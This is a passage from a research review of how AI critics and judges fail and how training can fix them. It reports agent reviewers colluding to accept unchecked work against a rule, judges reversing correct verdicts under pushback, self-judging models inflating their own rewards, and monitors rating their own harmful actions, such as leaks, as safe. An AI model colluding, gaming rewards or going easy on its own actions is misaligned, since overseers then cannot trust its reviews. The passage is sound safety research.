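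Skill does not explain the differences between models, though. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success of the ten and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash had nearly the lowest task success and colluded slightly more often, while Gemma 4 31B, whose task success was in between, colluded least. All ten were right far more than half the time, so they all faced the same incentive but responded to it differently.

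Since the agents' weights never change during the game, the points can only affect them as text in the prompt. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether that text matters, in a version of the game with only code tasks and two rounds of messages. For each of three models from different developers, 15 pairs of agents played ten episodes without scores, and no pair ever colluded.

### Whether accepting is a mistake

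There is a good case that it isn't. An agent whose partner has nearly always been right has reason to expect good work next time, and the game offers no way to say "I could not check this". The game scores a rejection as a claim that the work is wrong, so its design makes an agent that follows the rule appear mistaken in most episodes. Neither agent can get the log through. Cahyono accepts much of this defence and calls relying on a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed".

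However, the prompt does settle the conflict, by instructing each agent to maximise its reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". There is also little sign that the agents were weighing what their partners sent them. The rates that Luo and colleagues report for Qwen3.6-27B imply that 26 of the 200 pieces of work in the test games were wrong, and that reviewers accepted 21 of those (81%) and 124 of the 174 correct pieces (71%). With so few wrong pieces, the gap between the two rates means little. But the summaries evidently did not help reviewers tell good work from bad, so an acceptance indicated only that most work was correct.

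If a reviewer only has to predict whether work is correct, and wrongly approving work is about as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a track record is sound evidence and the rule wastes effort. The defence fails when the rule exists to catch rare failures. Suppose a company requires a reviewer to read the full test log before a payment system goes live. The company already expects the code to work, and has the rule to catch the one faulty release in a hundred. The author's 99 good releases don't help identify it. Outside the game, reviewers also aren't told after each verdict whether the work was correct, so a reviewer that stopped checking would build up a long record of approvals with no evidence that the work deserved them.

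The drift fits the definition of softening, because the agents became less likely to reject flawed work while their evidence stayed the same. But an agent that rejects everything catches every flaw and also wrongly rejects all sound work. So the agents gave up a precaution, but they may have been no worse at spotting flaws than before.

If the agents accepted only because of the incentive or the partner's record, they should go back to following the rule when those are removed. Cahyono saved 45 games, 15 per model, when both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed each with one change. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

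| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10 points off for each acceptance without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No rewards, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty gives the agents little feedback that could change their behaviour. When the partner's work is correct, an agent that accepts gains 10 points and loses 10, while an agent that rejects gains nothing, so the two verdicts score the same in most episodes.

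Replacing the partner is a harder test of the track-record defence, since the new partner has no record. Cahyono stopped the rewards and wiped one agent's memory. In a version with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono also told the other agent that its partner was new. That agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts, about as often as without the notice, and never mentioned the replacement in its stated reasons. The newcomers never accepted without rewards, but they started to when the rewards continued. Collusion then returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs that paired different models, so leniency towards work from one's own model cannot be the whole explanation.

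Cahyono also tried deleting only the private notes, but this made little difference, and both agents still accepted in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes. The habit can continue without the notes, though they may help it start.

The agents could still check work when they had the means. After Cahyono lifted the message limit, announced the change and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The announcement may have helped, because Luo and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in games where agents could send the log from the start and so could follow the rule. In those games, Qwen3.6-27B accepted work without the log in 35% of its verdicts, even with a lenient test of whether the log had arrived.

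### Paying for evidence

Luo and colleagues wanted a training reward that would not depend on how often the partner is right. Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting for any value of $p$, so a lucky guess earns nothing and there is no penalty to tune. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than an automatic rejection, so the agents also benefit from passing on the evidence. A simple program splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as delivered only if at least 99% of them appear verbatim in the partner's messages.

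The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, some with the tight message limit and some in which the agents could send the log. The agents still saw the old scores and still read that their rejections were wrong, so only the signal used to update the weights changed. Under the new signal, each verdict received the reward in the table, each private note received the reward of the verdict that followed it, and each message received the average reward of the two agents' verdicts.

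It also rewarded the agents for getting their own tasks right, since the same weights do both jobs. After four of the twelve training rounds, the version with that reward solved 86.7% of its tasks, and a version without it solved 80.8%.

On ten new task sequences, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% after it. The trained agents accepted 1 of 26 wrong pieces of work, compared with 21 for the untrained agents. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%. The researchers detected no real change, but their 95% interval ran from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so training may have modestly reduced task success.

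A model that had learned to reject everything would also have stopped colluding, so the games without the tight limit help check for this. Once the full log had arrived, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time and the untrained model 92.0%. Acceptances of correct work based on the full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts.

The trained agents also colluded much less than untrained ones in settings the training had not covered. When Luo and colleagues reworded the rule, halved the message limit or doubled it, the trained agents colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes, and the untrained ones in 40% to 52%. In episodes seven to ten, beyond the length of any training game, the rates were 2.5% for trained agents and 97.5% for untrained ones. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and its partner did so in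 69%.

The trained agents faced more pressure than the untrained ones. Because they kept rejecting, they were told 164 times over the test games that a rejection was wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. After such a message, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and they accepted in the next episode after 72% of those notes. Trained agents wrote such a note 32% of the time and accepted in the next episode after 9% of those notes.

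These results come from one model in one game, with a rule that can be enforced by comparing text. The same kind of reward could probably enforce a rule such as "approve only after the tests pass". Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not cover rules that require judging whether the evidence is adequate. Much of a critic's work involves that kind of judgment.

### Judges that yield to a rebuttal

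In the game, the pressure to accept comes from the score. When a model reviews a paper or a code change, the pressure often comes from the author, who replies that the reviewer is wrong. The author may be right, so a good reviewer should sometimes give way. The danger is that the reviewer gives way merely because the author objected, whether or not the objection is sound.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, presented the same disagreement to eight language models in two ways. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers took another model's reasoning for a different answer and either sent it as a follow-up message from the user or showed it beside the original answer and asked which was more accurate. The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time in the follow-up format and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side format. Only GPT-4o mini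 adopted it more often in the side-by-side format. When their original answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 45% of the time on average after a follow-up, compared with 31% when they saw the answers side by side.

Even follow-ups that asserted the rival answer without an argument, such as "The answer should be C", succeeded 84.5% of the time. They changed 92.9% of the models' wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones. Accuracy rose overall, but only because about half the original answers were wrong and every challenge to a wrong answer proposed the right one. If someone disputed every verdict of a judge that is right 80% of the time in this way, and those rates held, about 61 of every 100 verdicts would change from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. The judge's accuracy would fall to about 38%.

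Kim and Khashabi recommend putting both positions side by side in a new session, which gave the best balance of corrections to new errors. Consistent with this, Cahyono's agents went back to the rule after their memory was wiped. However, starting a new session also discards whatever the reviewer had legitimately learned from the earlier exchange.

AI judges can seem stable until someone argues with them. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot answers. When they repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked for a second look, none did. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, and when they claimed that experts disagreed, 74% did. In a further check, they chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19.4%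 of verdicts changed, and the changes did not favour the answer they had argued for. Their challenges could unsettle these judges, but that check gives no evidence that an author could steer one to any verdict they wanted.

About 64% of the reversals that Dutta and Moharir could compare with human preferences changed a right verdict to a wrong one. Most of the original verdicts were right, so most reversals did harm even though judges under pressure gave up a smaller share of their right verdicts (45%) than of their wrong ones (54%). A judge that reverses its verdicts almost regardless of whether they are right loses accuracy whenever it starts out better than chance.

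*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine more recent models on tasks such as deciding whether a text is harmful, toxic or written by AI. Trivial variations, such as repeating the request, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback changed 25% to 71%, and persuasion by another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62% to 91%. Between 56% and 63% of the reversals under scripted pushback, and 70% of those under adaptive persuasion, replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. A judge that started out about 60% accurate and reversed its verdicts at random would produce a split similar to the one under scripted pushback, so those figures do not show that the merits of the objections affected the verdicts.

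The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 points lower, though the adaptive persuader still changed about 70% of verdicts. Yielding did not always make the judges more lenient. Most reversals made the verdict stricter when the judges answered yes or no, but more lenient when they rated the same kinds of item from 1 to 5.

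Models also differ greatly in which kinds of pushback change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a single rate of changed answers hides this because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. They ran about 760,000 trials on eleven models, comparing each reply to pushback with a control in which they had deleted the pushback. On short moral dilemmas, a user who fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38 percentage points, while mild questioning raised it by only 5. Neither had an effect on Claude Opus 5. Where pushback did have an effect, it was nearly 40 points larger on dilemmas that the model had answered inconsistently to begin with. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A company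 choosing a reviewer would therefore need to test the particular model on close calls, using the kinds of objection its authors make.

Human reviewers sometimes change their scores too. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of reviews from 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. After the authors' rebuttals, 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell. These figures are not a benchmark for the AI judges, because the rebuttals could contain new evidence and clarifications, which most of the scripted challenges lacked. A closer comparison is *ReviewerToo* (2025), which tested AI reviewers on conference papers. Their performance fell after rebuttal rounds, possibly because they deferred too much to the authors. If developers then tuned such reviewers on authors' reactions, the deference could become part of the models' weights.

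### Training a model to keep a right answer

Rewarding a model for its final answer does little to stop it from abandoning right answers when challenged, because a model that gives up a right answer gets the same reward as one that was wrong throughout. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the change between a model's first answer and its answer after a challenge.

| First answer | Answer after the challenge | Reward |
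|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Each challenge disagrees with the model's first answer, supports it, or neutrally asks the model to verify it. The researchers chose the type of challenge at random and never revealed the solution, so a model cannot learn that disagreement means its first answer was wrong.

A model earns more reward for correcting an initial mistake than for being right both times, which could teach it to begin with mistakes. Xu and colleagues limited this risk by training mainly the second answer, and the accuracy of first answers rose or fell by no more than three points.

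The tests of ReCrit used multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. With the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a challenge raised average accuracy by 0.11 percentage points before training and by 0.17 points after training on final answers alone. With the full ReCrit system, the gain was 8.97 points, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 45.4% to 55.6%.

But the model got better at keeping right answers only when the new reward was used by itself. The share of questions on which it abandoned a right answer then fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, and the share on which it corrected a wrong one rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. Xu and colleagues' full system adds a second model that reads the candidate answers and settles on a final one. This raised corrections to 13.5%, but it raised abandoned right answers to 4.6%, above the level before training. With the smaller, 4-billion-parameter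 model, the full system increased abandoned right answers in chemistry from 1.5% to 6.0% of questions, and corrections from 1.0% to 16.5%.

These models were defending their own answers to questions with known solutions. A judge defending its verdict on someone else's work faces a similar choice, but often there is no answer key to compute the reward from. The training is also sensitive to the size of the penalty for staying wrong. Raising it from zero to 0.1 led the model to correct more mistakes, but at 0.4 it corrected far fewer and abandoned more right answers.

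## Models that judge their own work

Developers sometimes have one model answer the training prompts and then score its own answers. This avoids running a second model, and it works when no stronger judge is available. But every update to the model also changes the judge, so training can raise the reward by changing the judge as well as the answers.

Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to its own answer $y$. The direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average score fastest has two parts:

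$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the model already gives. The second term is zero when the judge is frozen. Many training algorithms use only the first term, but because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, an update meant to change the answers can also change the verdicts.

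*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A model whose answer breaks only the last rule earns two thirds of the reward. It can earn the rest by leaving the word out, or by wrongly judging that its answer doesn't contain the word.

### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues at Cohere started from the company's small Command R7B model. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of usually five to eight yes/no questions. During training, Command R7B wrote several answers to each prompt and judged each one against the checklist, and the share of "yes" verdicts set the reward. To measure real progress, they used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, such as length limits and required keywords.

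When the model was trained on its own verdicts without safeguards, the reward rose while the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. In this failure, called "always-yes collapse", the judge ends up approving almost every item for almost every answer. The training algorithm favours answers that score better than others to the same prompt, so it has little to learn from when they all score about the same.

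A rising reward and a falling test score could also come from a judge that never changed, as in the Game24 experiment. Another run makes that less likely here. When the researchers used the starting model as a separate, frozen judge, the IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. So the starting model was too poor a judge to improve the policy, but it didn't visibly harm it while the judge's weights stayed fixed. The comparison is imperfect because that run was only half as long. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B as the frozen judge, the score rose to 82.4% in the same 200 steps.

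Dash and colleagues blame the collapse partly on "correlated priors". A model that misreads an instruction when writing an answer will probably misread it again when checking the answer, so it is likely to be overconfident about the outputs it has to score. A judge that scores other models' answers well could still have this problem. They also blame "gradient coupling", their name for the second route to reward. Better answers and laxer verdicts both raise the training objective, and nothing in it favours better answers. A frozen copy of the model has the same blind spots but no coupling, so the flat result with the frozen judge suggests that coupling caused most of the collapse.

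### Keeping the judge strict

The remedies address both causes. The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random error. The researchers also keep training it as a judge. Some training examples have correct labels from outside the loop. Others reuse the model's own recent answers, with its votes as the labels. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Items in between get no label.

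They also added a penalty for "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one item. This discourages uniform approval, but an answer that fails one item may well satisfy the others, so the penalty also punishes some correct votes and its strength matters.

| Version | IFEval score after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, stronger penalty | 74.77% |
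| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty one fifth as strong | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

Adjacent versions in the table differ by less than a point. If the researchers scored one answer per prompt, a result near 75% has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the order of the versions may partly be chance. The total gain of 3.1 points is well short of the 8.5 points from the frozen GPT-OSS-20B judge, though that run was twice as long. These runs stopped at step 100, so they don't show whether the remedies would still hold at step 400. The method still depends on external labels, which are some of the supervision that self-judging was meant to avoid.

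A model's verdicts on its own work can improve during training if they contribute only a small part of its reward. In *StraTA* (2026), an AI agent identifies its own problematic steps. These verdicts add a small amount to a reward that depends mainly on whether the task succeeds, so the agent would gain little by approving everything it did. The verdicts' accuracy, measured against GPT-5.5's, rose from 72.6% at the start of training to 90.1% at step 50.

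### Earlier self-rewarding models

Milder forms of score inflation appeared soon after researchers began to train models on their own scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the scores a model gave its own answers served as its training reward. Over three rounds, its answers and its judging both improved, but the answers also grew longer.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model compared its own judgments, and used the results to train it as a judge. After one round, the model preferred the judgment with the higher score nearly every time, and its scores moved towards the maximum of 5. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole numbers. When most scores are near the maximum, the judge has less room to separate good answers from mediocre ones, although higher scores do no harm by themselves if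 training only compares answers with each other.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found limited gains when a model acted as its own judge. The model's win rate on a chatbot benchmark, adjusted for answer length, fell from 26.74% to 24.01% over successive rounds of training. Scores can inflate even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised essays using feedback from a model evaluator, and the evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell.

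So a model that accepts more of its own answers has not necessarily become a more lenient judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more convincing. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had the original model, with its weights frozen, judge the answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Because this judge had not changed, the answers must have become more convincing, which makes this appeasement. Zhou trained the model only on pairs of answers and never on verdicts, which may be why the increase came from the answers.

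Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and after training its acceptance rate was only 9 percentage points above its accuracy. Convincing errors can raise the acceptance rate less when most of the answers are already right.

Zhou also found an effective safeguard, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. The safeguard works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse. It also requires an answer that the judge can compare exactly, which rules out most written critiques.

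### Leniency towards an action just taken

A model can judge its own work too leniently even if nobody has trained it on its own verdicts. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as emails that leaked confidential documents and code changes. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other formats, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model took the action and rated it in a single reply. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

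In one test of code approval, the researchers planted comments in software projects that told the model to write insecure code, and kept the cases where it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Every code change in this test was insecure, so the result could in principle reflect a general readiness to approve.

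In a test with both working and failing code changes, GPT-5 rated a working change above a failing one in about 99% of comparisons (an AUROC of 0.99) when it judged them in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when it rated its own change in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. The drop occurred because its ratings of failing code rose more than its ratings of working code.

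Some individual ratings shifted much more. Claude Opus 4 rated certain leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw them in a new conversation, but 0 when the same leaks were its own actions. Reversals in which a model rated its own actions as riskier were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results concern a different failure from the one at Cohere. Command R7B's verdicts apparently softened because training rewarded approval. Khullar and colleagues changed only where the action appeared in the conversation, so the leniency they found is a standing bias, not a change from an earlier, stricter version of the model. Moving the action to a new conversation mostly avoids this self-attribution bias, but it would not make a judge strict again if training had changed its weights.

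Developers can easily overlook the bias because it is usually strongest for actions the model has just generated. They often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions that people or other models produced, pasted into the conversation as if the monitor had taken them. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code this way, it ranked working code above failing code about 99% of the time in every format. A developer who saw that result might choose to ask for the rating in a follow-up question, which is simpler and can be cheaper than a new conversation. But in use, the model would rate its own code, and the approval threshold chosen in testing could let through more failures than expected.

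Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are different models, so that comparison alone can't show that authorship matters. Khullar and colleagues therefore also had the models rate one another's code, and the inflation was concentrated where models rated their own. But some ratings still shifted substantially in a set of computer-use scenarios that the raters had not generated.

Telling a model who wrote the code has little effect on its rating. When Khullar and colleagues put the same insecure code in a new conversation and said that the model or another model had written it, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10. A test that only swaps author labels would therefore miss most of this bias. To detect it, a developer has to let the model act, then compare its rating in the same conversation with its rating in a new one. They made this comparison only in short exchanges, so the size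 of the effect after hours of work on one task is unknown.

### Separate critics from the same family

Many critics, including OpenAI's code reviewer, share a developer and sometimes an underlying model with the policy they review. If such a critic reviews the work in a separate conversation, self-attribution bias should mostly disappear. If its weights are frozen or separate from the policy's, an update to the policy cannot make it more lenient. Even when the two share weights, training need not make the critic lenient if their rewards are opposed, as they are for the debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained. But a related critic may still miss the same errors as the policy and prefer the same kinds of answers.

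*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on code, where a verdict is objectively right or wrong. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it passed code that had failed. They then divided its rate for its own code, or for code from other models in its family, by its rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The table gives some of the results.

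| Judge | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for its family's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Most of these judges wrongly approved a sibling model's code about as often as their own. GPT-5's ratios look extreme partly because 97% of its verdicts were right, so it seldom passed unrelated models' failures. A strong model's bugs may also be harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell to between 7 and 15 in three difficulty groups and to zero in the easiest. On IFEval, most ratios were close to 1. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2.

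Newer models also favour answers from their own family. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, two from each of four families, answer 620 medical questions from doctors and then rank all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that the family figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot isolate the effect of family. But if both figures are simple averages, they imply that a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling's answer about 1.2 places higher.

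Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the favouritism, so the judges were probably responding to style or content. This preference also appears in a new conversation, so the remedy for self-attribution bias does not remove it. However, the study has no doctors' rankings to compare with the models', and a judge can favour a familiar style without missing more errors.

A critic from another model family is not necessarily safer. Zhou's Qwen model also became better at fooling Google's Gemma-3-12B, which accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before training and 92% after it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems against several separate, frozen judges. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% with a slightly larger Llama judge, and from 27%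 to 89% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The Qwen judge was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, and across Wang's experiments, judges that were better at this tended to be fooled less. Replacing a good judge from the trained model's own family with a weaker one from another family could therefore increase the share of wrong answers accepted.

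## Critics scored by whether the author acts on their objections

It is much easier to find out whether an objection had an effect than whether it is correct, which usually takes an expert or an answer key. Researchers can let the policy revise its answer and reward the critic if the revision is better. Companies can track the share of their AI reviewer's comments that lead programmers to change the code, called the resolution rate, and tune the reviewer to raise it. Under either measure, a correct objection gets no credit if the author can't or won't act on it.

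### Critics rewarded for better revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of computer programs with a method they call CTRL. The critic and the model that writes the programs both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, but training changes only the critic's weights. Each round has four steps.

1. The frozen model writes a program for a competitive programming problem.
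2. The critic, which cannot run the program, describes its strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The frozen model rewrites the program with the critique in its prompt.
4. The researchers run the new program on a set of tests. The critic's reward is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

The critic writes several critiques of each program, and training favours those that score above the group's average. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the frozen model solved 7.88% of problems unaided. It solved 8.36% with critiques from the untrained critic and 11.76% with critiques from the trained one, or 15.15% after three rounds of criticism and revision. After the trained critic's critiques, 0.85% of programs went from right to wrong, compared with 1.82% before training.

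It is harder to tell whether the critic became more lenient. Xie and colleagues scored its verdicts with F1, which combines hit rate and precision. F1 rose from 34.2% to 45.0% on failing programs and from 88.2% to 93.2% on passing programs. F1 can rise while the hit rate falls, but if both versions of the critic judged the same programs, the two pairs of scores determine the underlying proportions. The share of all programs that the critic rightly called incorrect went from 5.2% to 5.0%, while the share of wrong verdicts fell from 20% to 12%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from fewer false alarms. The same arithmetic implies that most of the programs passed their tests, which is odd for a model that solves 8% of the problems. If the labels for passing and failing programs are swapped, the hit rate rose by about a tenth, so the critic did not become much more lenient in either case.

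However, the reward can fail to credit a critique that found the bug. If no critique of a program leads to a working revision, every critique scores zero, and the critic learns nothing from the group even if one critique found the bug. If some revisions work, a critique that found the bug but didn't help the model fix it scores below one that merely prompted a lucky rewrite.

### Too timid or too eager

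*Critique-RL* tested how this kind of reward affects a critic's judgment. The researchers used three versions of the reward to train a small critic on school mathematics problems, keeping the policy frozen.

| First answer | Revised answer | "Final answer" reward | "Change" reward | "Correction" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
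| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The "final answer" and "change" rewards made the critic too conservative. It protected right answers but did little to get wrong ones corrected. The "correction" reward made it too aggressive, and it led the policy to abandon right answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other kind.

The "final answer" and "change" rewards differ only by the score of the first answer, which the critic can't affect, so it makes sense that they had the same result. A simplified calculation shows why the "correction" reward pushed the other way. Let $q$ be the probability that the first answer is right, given everything the critic can see. If the critic approves, the policy keeps its answer. If the critic objects, assume that the policy always spoils a right answer, and repairs a wrong one with probability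 $s$. Objecting then pays when

$$\text{final answer: } q < \frac{s}{1+s} \qquad\quad \text{correction: } q < \frac{s}{0.2+s}$$

If the policy can repair 30% of its wrong answers, the "final answer" reward trains the critic to object only when an answer has less than a 23% chance of being right, so the critic approves an answer that is 75% likely to be wrong. Under the "correction" reward the threshold is 60%, so the critic objects to some answers that are probably right. For flaws that the policy can repair only 5% of the time, the thresholds fall to 5% and 20%, and under the "final answer" reward the critic should object only when it is at least 95% certain that the answer is wrong.

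The conservative critics appear to have really softened. The policy was frozen, so it kept making the same kinds of mistake, and the critics had the same evidence as before.

*Critique-RL* addresses this problem by rewarding the verdict directly. In the first stage of training, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In the second, it receives the "final answer" reward plus the weighted verdict reward, and a penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

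| Critic | Answers right after revision | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Trained with CTRL's reward | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The researchers also ran the second stage without the verdict reward or the penalty. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, a 3-billion-parameter critic gave the right verdict 68.2% of the time after the first stage. That fell to 61.6% after the reduced second stage but rose to 69.9% after the full one. On MATH, the reduced version lowered accuracy by only a point. Rewarding revisions alone can therefore make a critic's verdicts less accurate, though the size of the loss varies.

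In another of their tests, they paired the critics with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA, university-level questions unlike those in training. The model answered 21.6% of the questions correctly. The critic trained with CTRL's reward gave the right verdict on 21.3% of the answers, about what it would have scored by approving all of them, though the match doesn't prove that it did so. The fine-tuned critic scored only 24.4%, so reinforcement learning with CTRL's reward can't have caused most of the problem, but it didn't correct it either. The critic trained with the direct reward scored 51.1%.

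Even so, the reasoning model's accuracy rose by 7.4 points after it revised its answers with the CTRL-style critic. A critic can evidently get a good reward even when its verdicts are almost worthless, perhaps because a second attempt helps regardless of the critique's content.

### Requiring the policy to follow the critique

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tried to stop critics from getting credit for improvements they hadn't caused. They worked on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. On WritingBench, texts by the model Qwen3-8B averaged 72.33. When the model revised them without a critique, the average rose by 0.97 points. It rose by 0.55 points when the model was given a critique of a different text, and by 2.78 when the trained critic had critiqued the text being revised.

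The researchers trained that critic with a reward called TAISCORE, the "Targeted Actionable Improvement Score". A frozen judge reads the writing prompt, the original text, the critique and the revision. It rates how good the critique is, whether the revision follows it, whether the text improves on the point the critique raised, and whether everything still fits the prompt. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. Once the critic is trained, the researchers train the writing model to prefer its revised texts to its originals. In the "co-evolving" version, they alternate between training the critic and the writer for three rounds.

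| Critic used to train the writer | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.33 |
| Rewarded for the quality of the critique alone | 75.18 |
| Much larger model, not trained as a critic | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for a better revision alone | 75.63 |
| TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| TAISCORE, co-evolving | 76.72 |

The advantage over rewarding better revisions alone is only a third of a point. The published margins of error cover repeated sampling from one trained model, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The evidence for improvement over the untrained writer is stronger. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the TAISCORE-trained writer on 42 prompts and the untrained writer on 3.

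A correct objection scores poorly under this reward if the writer can't act on it. The judge is instructed to reserve high scores for "important, fixable issues" that the revision improves on by following the critique. The critic writes four critiques of each text and training compares them, so a demanding critique that the writer botches earns less reward than an easier one that the writer follows well.

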